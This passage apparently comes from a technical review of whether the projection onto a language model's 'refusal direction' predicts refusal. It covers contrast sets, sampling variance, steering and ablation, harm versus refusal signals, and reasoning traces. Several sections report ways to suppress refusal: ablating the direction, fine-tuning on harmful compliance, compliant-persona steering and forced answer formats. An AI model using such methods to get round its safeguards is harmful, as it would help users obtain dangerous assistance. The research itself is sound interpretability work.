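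| Contrast | Direction | Everyday | Alarming, harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful − everyday | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Harmful − alarming | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Alarming − everyday | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the refusal direction contrasts harmful prompts with everyday ones, the midpoint between the two groups is 2.1, and harmless prompts that sound alarming fall right at this threshold. When the direction instead contrasts harmful prompts with these alarming but harmless ones, the alarming prompts score the same as everyday prompts.

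The second direction is the best harm detector of the three, but it may not be the best predictor of refusal. If the model refuses some harmless prompts because of their wording, this direction will miss those refusals. A direction meant to predict over-refusal should instead come from comparing harmless but alarming prompts that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers. This requires a model that refuses enough of these prompts.

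In real models, the choice of contrast set changes the refusal direction considerably. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from refused harmful and answered harmless XSTest prompts, and another from a large general pool of prompts. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.70, an angle of about 46 degrees. Directions computed from different samples of the general pool had a mean similarity of 0.96.

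*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) tried to isolate over-refusal by replacing the harmful class with 128 harmless prompts that look harmful. Removing the resulting vector also made the model comply with more harmful prompts. The vector therefore overlapped with the one for refusing real harm, as the first and third directions do in the toy example.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied transformers alongside models such as Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They used both kinds of contrast set, computing the refusal direction as a difference of means between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and training a linear probe for harm on harmful prompts and harmless ones worded to sound harmful.

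Pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matching templates and lengths were used to check that probes weren't relying on wording. A classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these pairs, close to chance. A harm probe reached 0.99 in Falcon-Mamba-7B when it read each layer's output before the model added it to the residual stream.

When the researchers held out the hardest XSTest category entirely, the AUROC fell to 0.78. Training a probe on some harmless prompts with alarming wording therefore doesn't guarantee that it will recognize unfamiliar kinds as harmless.

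The probe's direction detected harm well, but amplifying it didn't control refusal, whereas amplifying the difference-of-means direction did. The two directions differ in fitting method as well as contrast set, so we can't attribute this result to the contrast set alone. The AUROCs measure harm detection, so we can't use them to judge which contrast set would predict refusal better.

### Prompts with mixed outcomes

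*The Instability of Safety* tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times across four temperatures. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

| Model | Prompts with more than one label in 20 runs | Mean share of the most common label at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 92.6% |
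| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3% | 93.2% |

Partial compliance accounts for much of the variation. Counting it as refusal lowers the average share of prompts with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" had slightly more consistent labels than others (a correlation of 0.18), so alarming wording doesn't seem to go with mixed outcomes in this data. Labels were least consistent for the 112 requests related to copyright, which need not sound dangerous. In 89% of them, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. These results come from harmful prompts only, so harmless prompts with alarming words could behave differently.

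Mixed outcomes limit what any forecast from the prompt can achieve. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the best single forecast is right with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, no forecast of a single response can be right more than 70% of the time. The projection is the same for every sample, so the most we can predict from it is the 70% refusal rate.

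The last column of the table gives a rough ceiling on prediction accuracy for these prompts. If we knew each prompt's most common label, we would predict a single response from Llama-3.1-8B correctly about 93% of the time at temperature 1.0. The true ceiling is somewhat lower, because we estimate the most common label's share from only five responses per prompt. With two equally likely labels, the more common one makes up 69% of five responses on average, although each label's true share is 50%.

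The rule for combining samples matters most for borderline prompts. Under Karne's rule, a prompt counts as refused only if all eight responses fail to comply. If each response independently has a 90% chance of not complying, the prompt counts as refused with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A projection that correctly indicated a high refusal rate would be scored as wrong more than half the time.

A prompt with a projection near the threshold may still get the same outcome every time. Suppose a fitted curve gives a 50% chance of refusal at some projection. The model might refuse each prompt there half the time, or it might always refuse half of the prompts and always answer the rest. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two responses per prompt. Two responses to the same prompt would have the same outcome half the time in the first case and every time in the second.

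In the first case, the projection would already contain everything that can be known about the outcome, so a better direction would not help. In the second, a better direction or a trained probe could in principle predict every response.

No published study seems to have compared the projection with refusal rates over repeated samples. Such a study would need many responses per prompt, because the standard error of an estimated rate is

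√(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of responses. For a prompt with a true rate of 50%, this is 18 percentage points with eight responses and 11 with 20. Karne's data could support a first attempt, since they include projections and eight responses per prompt. Grouping prompts with similar projections would reduce the noise in the average refusal rate, and the spread of rates within each group would show how often a projection near the threshold goes with a truly mixed outcome.

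## Experiments that change the projection

The results so far are correlations. Refused prompts tend to have higher projections, but a harmful request might raise the projection and trigger a refusal through separate mechanisms. An intervention can test this by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the activation's component along the refusal direction. If the model then refuses more or less often, that component must influence refusal.

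In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that, across 13 open chat models, removing the activations' component along the refusal direction reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This is some reason to expect the projection to predict refusal on new kinds of prompts, because a component that helps cause refusal should be more reliable than one that tracks full stops or subject matter. We can't tell from these results how accurate the predictions will be.

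### From causal effect to forecast

Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever p + u > 0, where p is the projection and u is the combined effect of everything else in the activation. Suppose also that p and u are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that u has an SD of 1. The model then refuses half of all prompts. If we predict refusal whenever p is positive, and σ is the SD of p, then

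accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(σ / √(σ² + 1)) / π

The table compares this accuracy with the effect of adding 5 to every projection or subtracting 5 from it.

| SD of projection | Refused after adding 5 | Refused after subtracting 5 | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 53% |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 90% |

The intervention switches refusal on and off in every row, but the forecast ranges from nearly useless to good. To get from a causal effect to an accurate forecast, we need three more premises:

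- The effect occurs with changes as small as the natural differences between prompts.
- Other components rarely decide the outcome.
- The projection varies among the prompts we want to forecast.

Experimental pushes can be much larger than the natural differences between prompts. In Phi-4-mini, one push tested by Goel and colleagues raised refusal of harmless instructions from 2% to 72%. It also raised the share of degenerate responses, such as repetitive text, from 3% to 45%, so at least 17% of responses counted as both. A push of equal size in a random direction produced only 4% refusals, so the effect depended on the direction. But because the push often broke the model's writing, its effect is weak evidence about two ordinary prompts with slightly different projections.

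Other components matter most when the projection is close to the threshold. In the middle row of the table, the forecast is right 75% of the time overall but only 54% of the time for prompts with a projection of 0.1. A large change to the projection hides this problem because it outweighs the effects of the other components.

A component can also be necessary for refusal without varying much between prompts, so showing that it is necessary doesn't show that it predicts which prompts the model will refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that OLMo-3-7B's activations varied less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of random directions with a matching covariance. The projection could still predict refusal well despite this low variance, because AUROC depends on the gap between refused and answered prompts relative to their spread. We therefore have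 to measure that gap instead of inferring it from an intervention.

### The reciprocal test of clinical guidance

A better experiment for our purposes shifts the projection without editing activations. Goel and colleagues did this by adding a clinician-developed protocol to their prompts. The protocol lowered the projection by about 2 to 4 SD in Phi-4-mini, and refusals fell too. But the protocol also tells the model what to write, so the lower projection may not have caused the fall in refusals.

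To test this, the researchers measured the average fall in the projection under the protocol. They then lowered the projection by that amount without the protocol, and raised it by the same amount with the protocol in place. If the protocol works partly through the refusal direction, lowering the projection should reduce refusals and raising it should bring some back. As a control, they applied shifts of equal size in a random direction.

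The test used every post that a model had originally refused and, where possible, an equal number that it had engaged with, so about half the posts should have produced refusals at the start. But when the researchers regenerated the responses without changing anything, Phi-4-mini refused only 35.3% of its 646 Reddit posts. At least 95 of the 323 original refusals had disappeared, presumably because of random sampling or inconsistent judging, and no forecast from the prompt could have predicted those changes.

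The table gives the percentage of posts refused, counting deferrals and generic non-engagement as refusals.

| Model and dataset | No protocol | Projection lowered | Random shift | Protocol | Projection raised | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 35.3 | 15.2 | 32.8 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, SH-Detection | 37.4 | 16.3 | 38.7 | 18.5 | 47.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, X-Sensitive | 39.9 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 13.8 |
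| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 34.0 | 14.9 | 31.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SH-Detection | 29.6 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X-Sensitive | 39.1 | 23.9 | 30.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

On the Reddit posts, lowering the projection in Phi-4-mini cut refusal from 35.3% to 15.2%, and raising it under the protocol increased refusal from 1.7% to 10.5%, both as expected. The random shifts had neither effect. The protocol therefore seems to work partly through the refusal direction, and a shift of the size that instructions can produce is enough to change responses. If new instructions lower the projection in this model, that is some evidence that the model will refuse less.

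The size of the change in refusal is harder to predict. On the Reddit posts without the protocol, lowering the average projection to its level with the protocol still left the model refusing 15.2% of posts, compared with 1.7% under the protocol itself. With the protocol, raising the average projection back to its level without the protocol brought refusals to only 10.5%, compared with 35.3% without the protocol. A probability curve fitted without the protocol would thus predict too many refusals with it. On SH-Detection and X-Sensitive, raising the projection pushed refusal above its original level, so the same kind of curve would predict too few refusals at the higher projection.

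The Phi-4-mini results also call for caution because the researchers shifted the activations at every token position, including those in the response, whereas a forecast uses only the final position in the prompt. They also chose the layer partly by how well it predicted refusal of these posts. When they repeated the Reddit test at a layer chosen using only generic instructions, lowering the projection cut refusal to 18.7%, but a random shift also cut it, to 24.0%. Raising the projection under this protocol still increased refusal to 8.2%, compared with 2.0% for a random shift.

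The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more mixed. Goel and colleagues describe the effects of lowering the projection and of random shifts as comparable, which is true mainly of explicit refusals. On the Reddit posts, explicit refusals fell from 18.6% to 6.2% when the projection was lowered and to 7.7% after a random shift. But the random shift barely changed the total refusal rate, because deferrals and generic replies rose from 15.4% to 24.0%. It seems to have changed how the model refused more than how often it refused. Lowering the projection reduced both kinds of refusal.

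In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the projection under the protocol by as much as the protocol itself shifts it restored no refusals. The strongest push tested produced refusals for 23% of Reddit posts and 70% of X-Sensitive posts, so the direction can still affect refusal under the protocol. A higher projection therefore need not predict more refusals once the protocol is in place.

Without the protocol, the projection predicts refusal less accurately in Phi-4-mini than in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the causal result is clearer in Phi-4-mini.

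*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested gpt-oss-20b by inserting arguments for compliance into the model's reasoning. This turned 6 of 10 refusals into answers, and the projection onto the refusal direction fell as the arguments became stronger. But the projections onto about one in five random directions, drawn to match the activations' covariance, changed more. The fall was therefore not good evidence that the refusal direction was responsible.

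### Evidence for other components

The interventions on suicidal disclosures also suggest that different kinds of refusal depend on different components. Removing the refusal direction from Phi-4-mini's activations cut explicit refusals of the Reddit posts from 19.7% to 0.5%, but non-explicit refusals rose from 15.6% to 18.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it nearly eliminated both kinds. This matches the forecasting results, in which the projection predicted non-explicit refusals fairly well in Llama-3.1-8B but only slightly better than chance in Phi-4-mini.

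Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for a wider range of requests. Their 11 categories included harmful requests, incomplete requests, requests that need abilities the model lacks, and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same category typically had similarities of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

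Despite these differences, steering along each direction had similar effects. The researchers tested each one on 100 harmful prompts (meaning any the model should decline) and 100 benign ones. The unsteered model refused half of each group. After steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except for the direction from incomplete requests. Steering along that direction raised refusal to only 65% of harmful and 70% of benign prompts in Llama-3-8B, and had no visible effect in Qwen-7B.

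This similarity comes partly from the steering strength, which the researchers set high enough for the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything. The paper still reports a similar trade-off at weaker strengths, but the directions for non-safety refusals take effect more gradually.

The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B along the direction derived from requests that treat it as human, the model cited its limitations as an AI in all 25 refusals they classified. With the direction derived from incomplete requests, the model treated the request as unclear in 76% of responses.

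The directions overlap, so a strong push along one also moves the model's activations along the others. This helps explain why steering along any of them has similar effects. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 20 along one moves the projection onto the other by 10.

The directions could still rank prompts differently. Suppose prompts vary along two independent coordinates, with SDs of 0.1 and 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the correlation between the prompts' projections onto them is only 0.06. So two directions can have similar effects when activations are pushed strongly along them, yet give nearly unrelated forecasts.

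Removing the direction computed from safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety categories. Those refusals must depend partly on other components, so we expect the projection onto a safety-based direction to fail to predict some of them.

### When removing the component increases refusal

In an experiment on OLMo-3-7B in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing the component along the refusal direction at a single layer increased refusal of 100 held-out harmful requests from 62% to 78%. Removing this component usually reduces refusal. The intervention changed the outcome for half of the requests, with the model refusing 33 that it had previously answered and answering 17 that it had previously refused.

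The controls make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. Removing each of five random directions changed no outcomes, and removing a direction related to the model's persona changed one. The new responses were also coherent, but in all 17 new answers the model agreed to help and then redirected the user, so it may not have given the harmful help requested.

The random controls are weaker than they look because removing a random direction may change the activations less than removing the refusal direction does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. If the component along the refusal direction was much larger, removing it disturbed the model more. The study of suicidal disclosures avoids this problem by using random shifts of equal size.

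Outcomes may have changed in both directions because removing the component sets the projection to zero for every prompt, which lowers positive projections but raises negative ones. If the answered requests mostly had negative projections and the refused ones mostly had positive projections, the intervention would push some answers toward refusal and some refusals toward answers. In that case, the original projection could have predicted refusal well even though removing the component increased refusal overall. The paper doesn't report the projections of these requests, so this is a guess. Comparing the sign of each request's original projection with how its outcome changed would test it.

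After the intervention, every request had the same projection at that layer, but the model still refused 78 and answered 22. Later layers could distinguish the requests only by using the rest of the activation, so other components must have helped determine the outcome. Because those components may partly duplicate the information the projection contained before the intervention, we can't tell how much accuracy a forecast would lose by using the projection alone.

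The result also depends on the type of intervention. A different method of removing the same direction, tested on another set of requests, reduced refusal from 25% to zero.

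## When the projection and the response disagree

A forecast from the projection fails when the model answers a prompt whose projection is high or refuses one whose projection is low. Gemma-4-31B-IT did both with indirect harmful requests, though it answered far more requests above the 3.44 SD threshold than it refused below it. Some of these errors are probably noise near the threshold, but researchers have begun to identify the causes of others.

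### Harm and refusal at different positions

One cause is that a model can represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a prompt without representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* studied this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At both the last token of the request and the prompt-final position, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and, separately, those of answered harmless prompts. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused.

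At the last token of the request, the activations of refused harmless prompts and answered harmful prompts grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. At the final position of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also tested neighboring tokens, and only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of prompt by harm in all three models.

The comparison is less well controlled for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers had to take many of the answered harmful prompts from a third dataset, SORRY-Bench. Those prompts may have been milder or worded differently. Judging from an appendix, the researchers also seem to have selected answered harmful prompts separately for each position, based on how the model responded when generation began there. If so, the results don't show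 the same harmful prompts changing sides between the two positions.

The grouping by harm is also weaker for individual prompts than for averages. The table shows how many mismatched prompts had a Latent Guard score that matched their harm label at the last token of the request. The score compares a prompt's similarity to the harmful average with its similarity to the harmless average.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts on the harmless side | Answered harmful prompts on the harmful side |
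|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

Llama-2 fits the pattern well. In the other two models, more than 40% of the harmful prompts that were answered scored on the harmless side, so those models may have answered many of those prompts because they didn't represent them as harmful.

For Llama-2, the researchers plotted this score against the equivalent score at the prompt-final position. They describe a relatively strong positive correlation for refused harmful and answered harmless prompts. Some correlation is unavoidable here, because two groups at opposite corners of a plot produce one even if the scores are unrelated within each group. The mismatched prompts are more informative. Refused harmless prompts had clearly negative harm scores, and many answered harmful prompts had positive ones.

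The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, held-out instructions that the model refused had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those it accepted averaged −0.14. Yet adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction produced them 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2.

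To separate recognizing harm from refusing, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A model that represents the request as more harmful should become more likely to answer "Certainly", while one that is only more inclined to refuse should become more likely to answer "No".

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed many replies about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left them as "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed replies to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama-3 gave similar results with a reworded question.

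This is good evidence that the directions do different things, although the researchers added the refusal direction at every input token and the harmfulness direction only at tokens before the added question. When they restricted the refusal direction to those earlier tokens, it had almost no effect. The contrast therefore depends partly on position, which fits the idea that refusal forms late in the prompt. The drop in refusal after deleting the post-instruction tokens also fits this idea. The drop also occurred in Qwen2, where refusal of harmful requests fell from 98% to 81.3%.

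The test also raises the possibility that a harmless yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "No" has a high projection even though the model answers it. This could happen if the refusal direction partly encodes a tendency to say "No", but nobody seems to have checked.

### Two signals in one direction

Taking the projection at the prompt-final position doesn't guarantee that it measures only refusal. Suppose the activation there shifts by a vector a when a prompt is harmful and by a vector b when the model is going to refuse. If the model refuses a share ρ₁ of the harmful prompts and a share ρ₀ of the harmless ones, the difference of means is

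r = a + (ρ₁ − ρ₀) b

With refusal rates of 98% and 1%, this is a + 0.97b. A direction built from harm labels therefore contains the whole harm signal and nearly all of the refusal signal. How mismatched prompts project onto it depends on which signal is larger. The table gives the projections of four kinds of prompt, assuming that a and b are perpendicular and that answered harmless prompts project to zero.

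| Length of a (harm) | Length of b (refusal) | Answered harmless | Answered harmful | Refused harmless | Refused harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The midpoint between the harmful and harmless means is about 2.2 in both rows. With this midpoint as the threshold, the projection correctly predicts the response to all four kinds of prompt when the refusal signal is larger. When the harm signal is larger, it wrongly predicts that the model will refuse the harmful prompts it answers and answer the harmless prompts it refuses.

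Karne's data allow a rough guess about Gemma-4-31B-IT. On average, the indirect requests that the model answered projected 0.40 times as far above ordinary prompts as those it refused. This ratio is 0.2 in the first row of the table and 0.8 in the second. On this simple account, the model's refusal direction mixes a harm signal with a somewhat larger refusal signal. The harm signal's true share could be lower, since some of the answered requests may have been close to refusal.

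The harm part of the mixture also depends on the subjects in the fitting prompts. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The harm part would probably add less to the projection of a harmful prompt from a category missing from the fitting set, even if the model was equally likely to refuse it.

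Labeling prompts by the model's response helps only if refusal doesn't coincide with harm in the prompts being compared. Contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones gives a + b, almost the same mixture as labeling by harm. If the prompts are all harmful or all harmless, comparing refused with answered ones cancels the harm signal a. Comparing refused harmful prompts with refused harmless ones instead cancels the refusal signal b. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* cites earlier work by Siu and colleagues in which a direction of this last kind did not effectively induce refusal, as we would expect if only the harm signal remained.

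### Low projections followed by refusal

Models often refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lack of knowledge when a user asks about a person who doesn't exist. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compares these knowledge refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One set consists of requests for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a neighbor, the Library of Congress and the management office of the user's building. A model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two.

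For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a difference of means by subtracting the mean activation for the matched answered prompts from the mean for the refused ones, both at the prompt-final position. They also trained linear probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Each test had equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

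| Model | Cosine between the two directions | Safety probe on safety refusals | Safety probe on knowledge refusals | Knowledge probe on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 82% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 82% | 81% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 86% | 86% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 81% | 84% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 82% | 84% | 61% |

The cosines mean that the safety direction captures 71% to 79% of the distance between refused and answered knowledge questions. These are each model's highest values, because the researchers took them from the layer where the two directions were most closely aligned. The overlap also appeared in a second dataset of 125 matched examples based on XSTest, where the cosine in Qwen3.5-9B was 0.76.

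Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along a shared direction halfway between the two. This percentage follows directly from the cosine between the two directions and would be 71% even if they were perpendicular, so they overlap less than it suggests.

A probe trained on safety refusals detected both safety and knowledge refusals about equally well, but one trained on knowledge refusals did little better than chance on safety refusals. The second probe may rely on signs that a name is fictional or unfamiliar, which don't indicate whether a request is harmful.

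This suggests that a projection built from harmful prompts should detect some knowledge refusals without any examples of them, though it would still make mistakes. The safety probes misclassified 14% to 19% of the knowledge prompts. The usual refusal direction might do worse, because it is not trained to separate the classes and its harmful and harmless prompts are not closely matched. Joad and colleagues found less overlap, but their categories of refusal were also less closely matched.

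A threshold set on harmful prompts could cause more misses than the angle alone. Suppose that safety refusals average 5 SD above answered prompts and the threshold is at the midpoint, 2.5 SD. If knowledge refusals shift the activations by the same distance, at a cosine of 0.75 with the refusal direction, they average 3.75 SD and most are above the threshold. If they shift the activations only half as far, they average 1.9 SD and most are below it. The projection would still rank them above answered questions, but the threshold would wrongly predict that the model will answer most of them.

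The cosines and probe accuracies were measured on clear cases. Each set of prompts had two that a model should refuse and two that it should answer. The researchers kept a set only if all six models in their main analysis, three original and three further tuned to refuse, did so correctly on all four prompts. A model's response would be harder to predict on questions where it sometimes guesses and sometimes declines.

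Knowledge refusals could make up a large share of refusals in ordinary use. Before any extra tuning, Llama-3-8B declined 17% of questions in TriviaQA and 31% in Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. These rates may be unreliable, because the same evaluation found that the model refused only 21% of AdvBench prompts, whereas *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measured 96%.

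Even harmful-topic prompts that the model refuses can have low scores if their subject is far from the prompts used to build the direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* scored technical questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in Llama-3.1-8B, using a direction built from BeaverTails. Questions that the model refused in at least six of ten runs had an average cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.03 for benign prompts and 0.34 for a harmful reference set. A threshold halfway between the benign and harmful averages, about 0.19, would therefore misclassify a typical question from the mostly refused group as one the model would answer.

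The cosine ranked questions better than that threshold suggests, since its average rose steadily from questions the model never refused to those it mostly refused. A threshold fitted to technical questions might work reasonably well. Over-refusal is harder to predict if, as in Gemma-2-9B, the refusal direction captures only about a tenth of the distance between refused and answered harmless prompts.

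The projection and the response can also disagree because of the choice of layer. In Llama-2, refusals of harmless prompts become visible only in later layers, so an early-layer projection would tend to miss them.

### High projections followed by an answer

A high projection leads to refusal only if the rest of the model turns it into one, and fine-tuning can weaken that link. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models then accepted harmful instructions that were not in the training data. The paper then subtracted the mean activation for accepted harmless instructions from the mean activation for the newly accepted harmful ones, both taken at the final position of the prompt.

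Adding the resulting direction to the activations of held-out harmless instructions still produced high refusal rates, though slightly lower ones after more fine-tuning. The harmful instructions that the models now answered therefore seem to have stayed on the refusal side of harmless ones. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from steering and not from the projections of individual prompts, but it suggests that a threshold chosen before fine-tuning could predict far too many refusals afterward.

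Something similar may happen when a model takes on a persona. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a compliant persona lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. The steering took place in a late layer, so it could not have changed a projection from an earlier layer. At the steered layer, the persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction, so a projection there would have fallen.

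The paper concludes that persona blocks the expression of refusal after the model has computed it. In its strongest result, removing the persona component restored refusal to 96.8%, but the removal was at the same layer as the steering and so largely undid it. Removing the component two layers later, a somewhat more informative test, restored refusal to 85.9%. The drop in refusal overstates how often the model helped, since 56% of the steered responses were degenerate.

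Persona instructions are more relevant to forecasting, but the safety tests did not use them. An instruction is part of the prompt, so every layer processes it, and it could change the projection before a late layer has any effect. Whether the projection would then track refusal is an open question.

### Answer formats and reaffirmed questions

When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the score and the refusal rate fell together, at least in one model, so the score would have correctly predicted fewer refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* presented the same technical questions in multiple-choice form, with an instruction fixing the form of the reply. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused them in that form. For questions it had mostly refused when they were open-ended, the average cosine fell from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.035, close to the level of benign prompts.

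It is less clear that the drop in refusal caused the drop in the score. The multiple-choice prompts also had different instructions and included answer options, and either difference could shift the activations independently of refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines were close to zero in both formats. The model had refused few of the open-ended questions, so the relevant groups contained only 40 and 27 questions, and the paper presents the result as suggestive.

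The answer format also affected refusal later in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the choice of answer. Disabling ten of them raised the probability of the response opening with a typical refusal word from under 1% to about 5%. Most of the heads' effect came well after the layer where the paper measured the cosine. A format requirement could therefore suppress a refusal that an earlier projection had correctly indicated, although these heads had only a small effect.

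Refusal can also depend on whether a prompt asserts a claim or only asks about it. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-VL-27B with 108 matched sets. The model refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% of the same claims phrased as questions, and 19.4% of the questions that came with a reaffirmation of the claim. Reaffirming the claim recovered about half of the lost refusals and reversed only part of the refusal-related change in the activations, so the activations moved broadly in line with the refusal rate.

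That comparison covers activations at 21 positions near the end of the prompt, which contain much more information than a single projection. A separate test by Xu and colleagues suggests activations at the final position alone can lack part of the signal. In seven cases where the model refused the statement but not the question, activations at the final position accounted for the difference in only four or five, depending on the layer, while activations over the last 22 positions accounted for it in all seven. A plausible reason is that later layers can draw on earlier tokens, so relevant information can reach the final position after the layer where a developer measures the projection.

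### Refusals that form during reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before the response that the user sees. The projection at the prompt-final position is fixed before the trace begins, so the trace can still change whether the model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tests the size of this effect in four open models with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts.

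For each prompt, the researchers generated five reasoning traces and then five responses from each trace. An automatic grader scored every response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared the standard deviation (SD) of all the scores for a prompt with the average SD of the scores within each trace. For example, if a prompt had two traces, one that always led to refusal and one that always led to full compliance, the SD would be 0.5 across the prompt but zero within each trace.

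Fixing the trace reduced the variation for many prompts in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average SD among responses from the same trace was only 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the trace was complete. Even without a fixed trace, this model varied least, because it refused a large share of the prompts every time. A projection could predict such consistent refusals well even if the reasoning determined them, as long as every trace led to the same result.

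The difficult prompts are those for which different traces lead to different outcomes. To study them, the researchers selected prompts whose scores had an SD of at least 0.43 overall but an average SD of at most 0.03 within a trace. If every score were 0 or 1, an SD of at least 0.43 would mean a refusal rate between about 24% and 76%, so a forecast of a single response from the prompt alone could be right at most about 76% of the time. Because these prompts were chosen as extreme cases, they don't show how often the trace determines the outcome in ordinary use.

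The researchers cut the traces of 32 such prompts after each sentence and had the model complete each truncated trace ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the variation among completions dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies, it fell more gradually over the trace.

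Small differences in the wording of a response's opening sentence could greatly change whether the model complied. For one prompt, two openings that described the request in nearly the same way led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. In a second model trained to imitate the same larger model, they led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Random sampling can produce such small differences in wording, so they can't be predicted from the prompt.

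The end of the prompt still contains information related to refusal in these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions separately from the template tokens before the trace and from the tokens of the trace. Removing such directions from the activations increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models. The effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason first, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Because the removal also affected the model while it wrote the trace, the result doesn't show that refusal was determined by the end of the prompt.

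For a reasoning model, then, a projection at the end of the prompt can at best predict the refusal rate across possible traces. A later measurement might do better. In the distilled Llama model, measuring after the first sentence of the trace could capture much of the difference between outcomes, while GPT-OSS-20B would probably need more of the trace. But measuring later requires generating part of the output, which loses some of the advantage of predicting from the prompt. The same limit applies beyond reasoning traces, since any text after the measured position can change the response without changing the projection.
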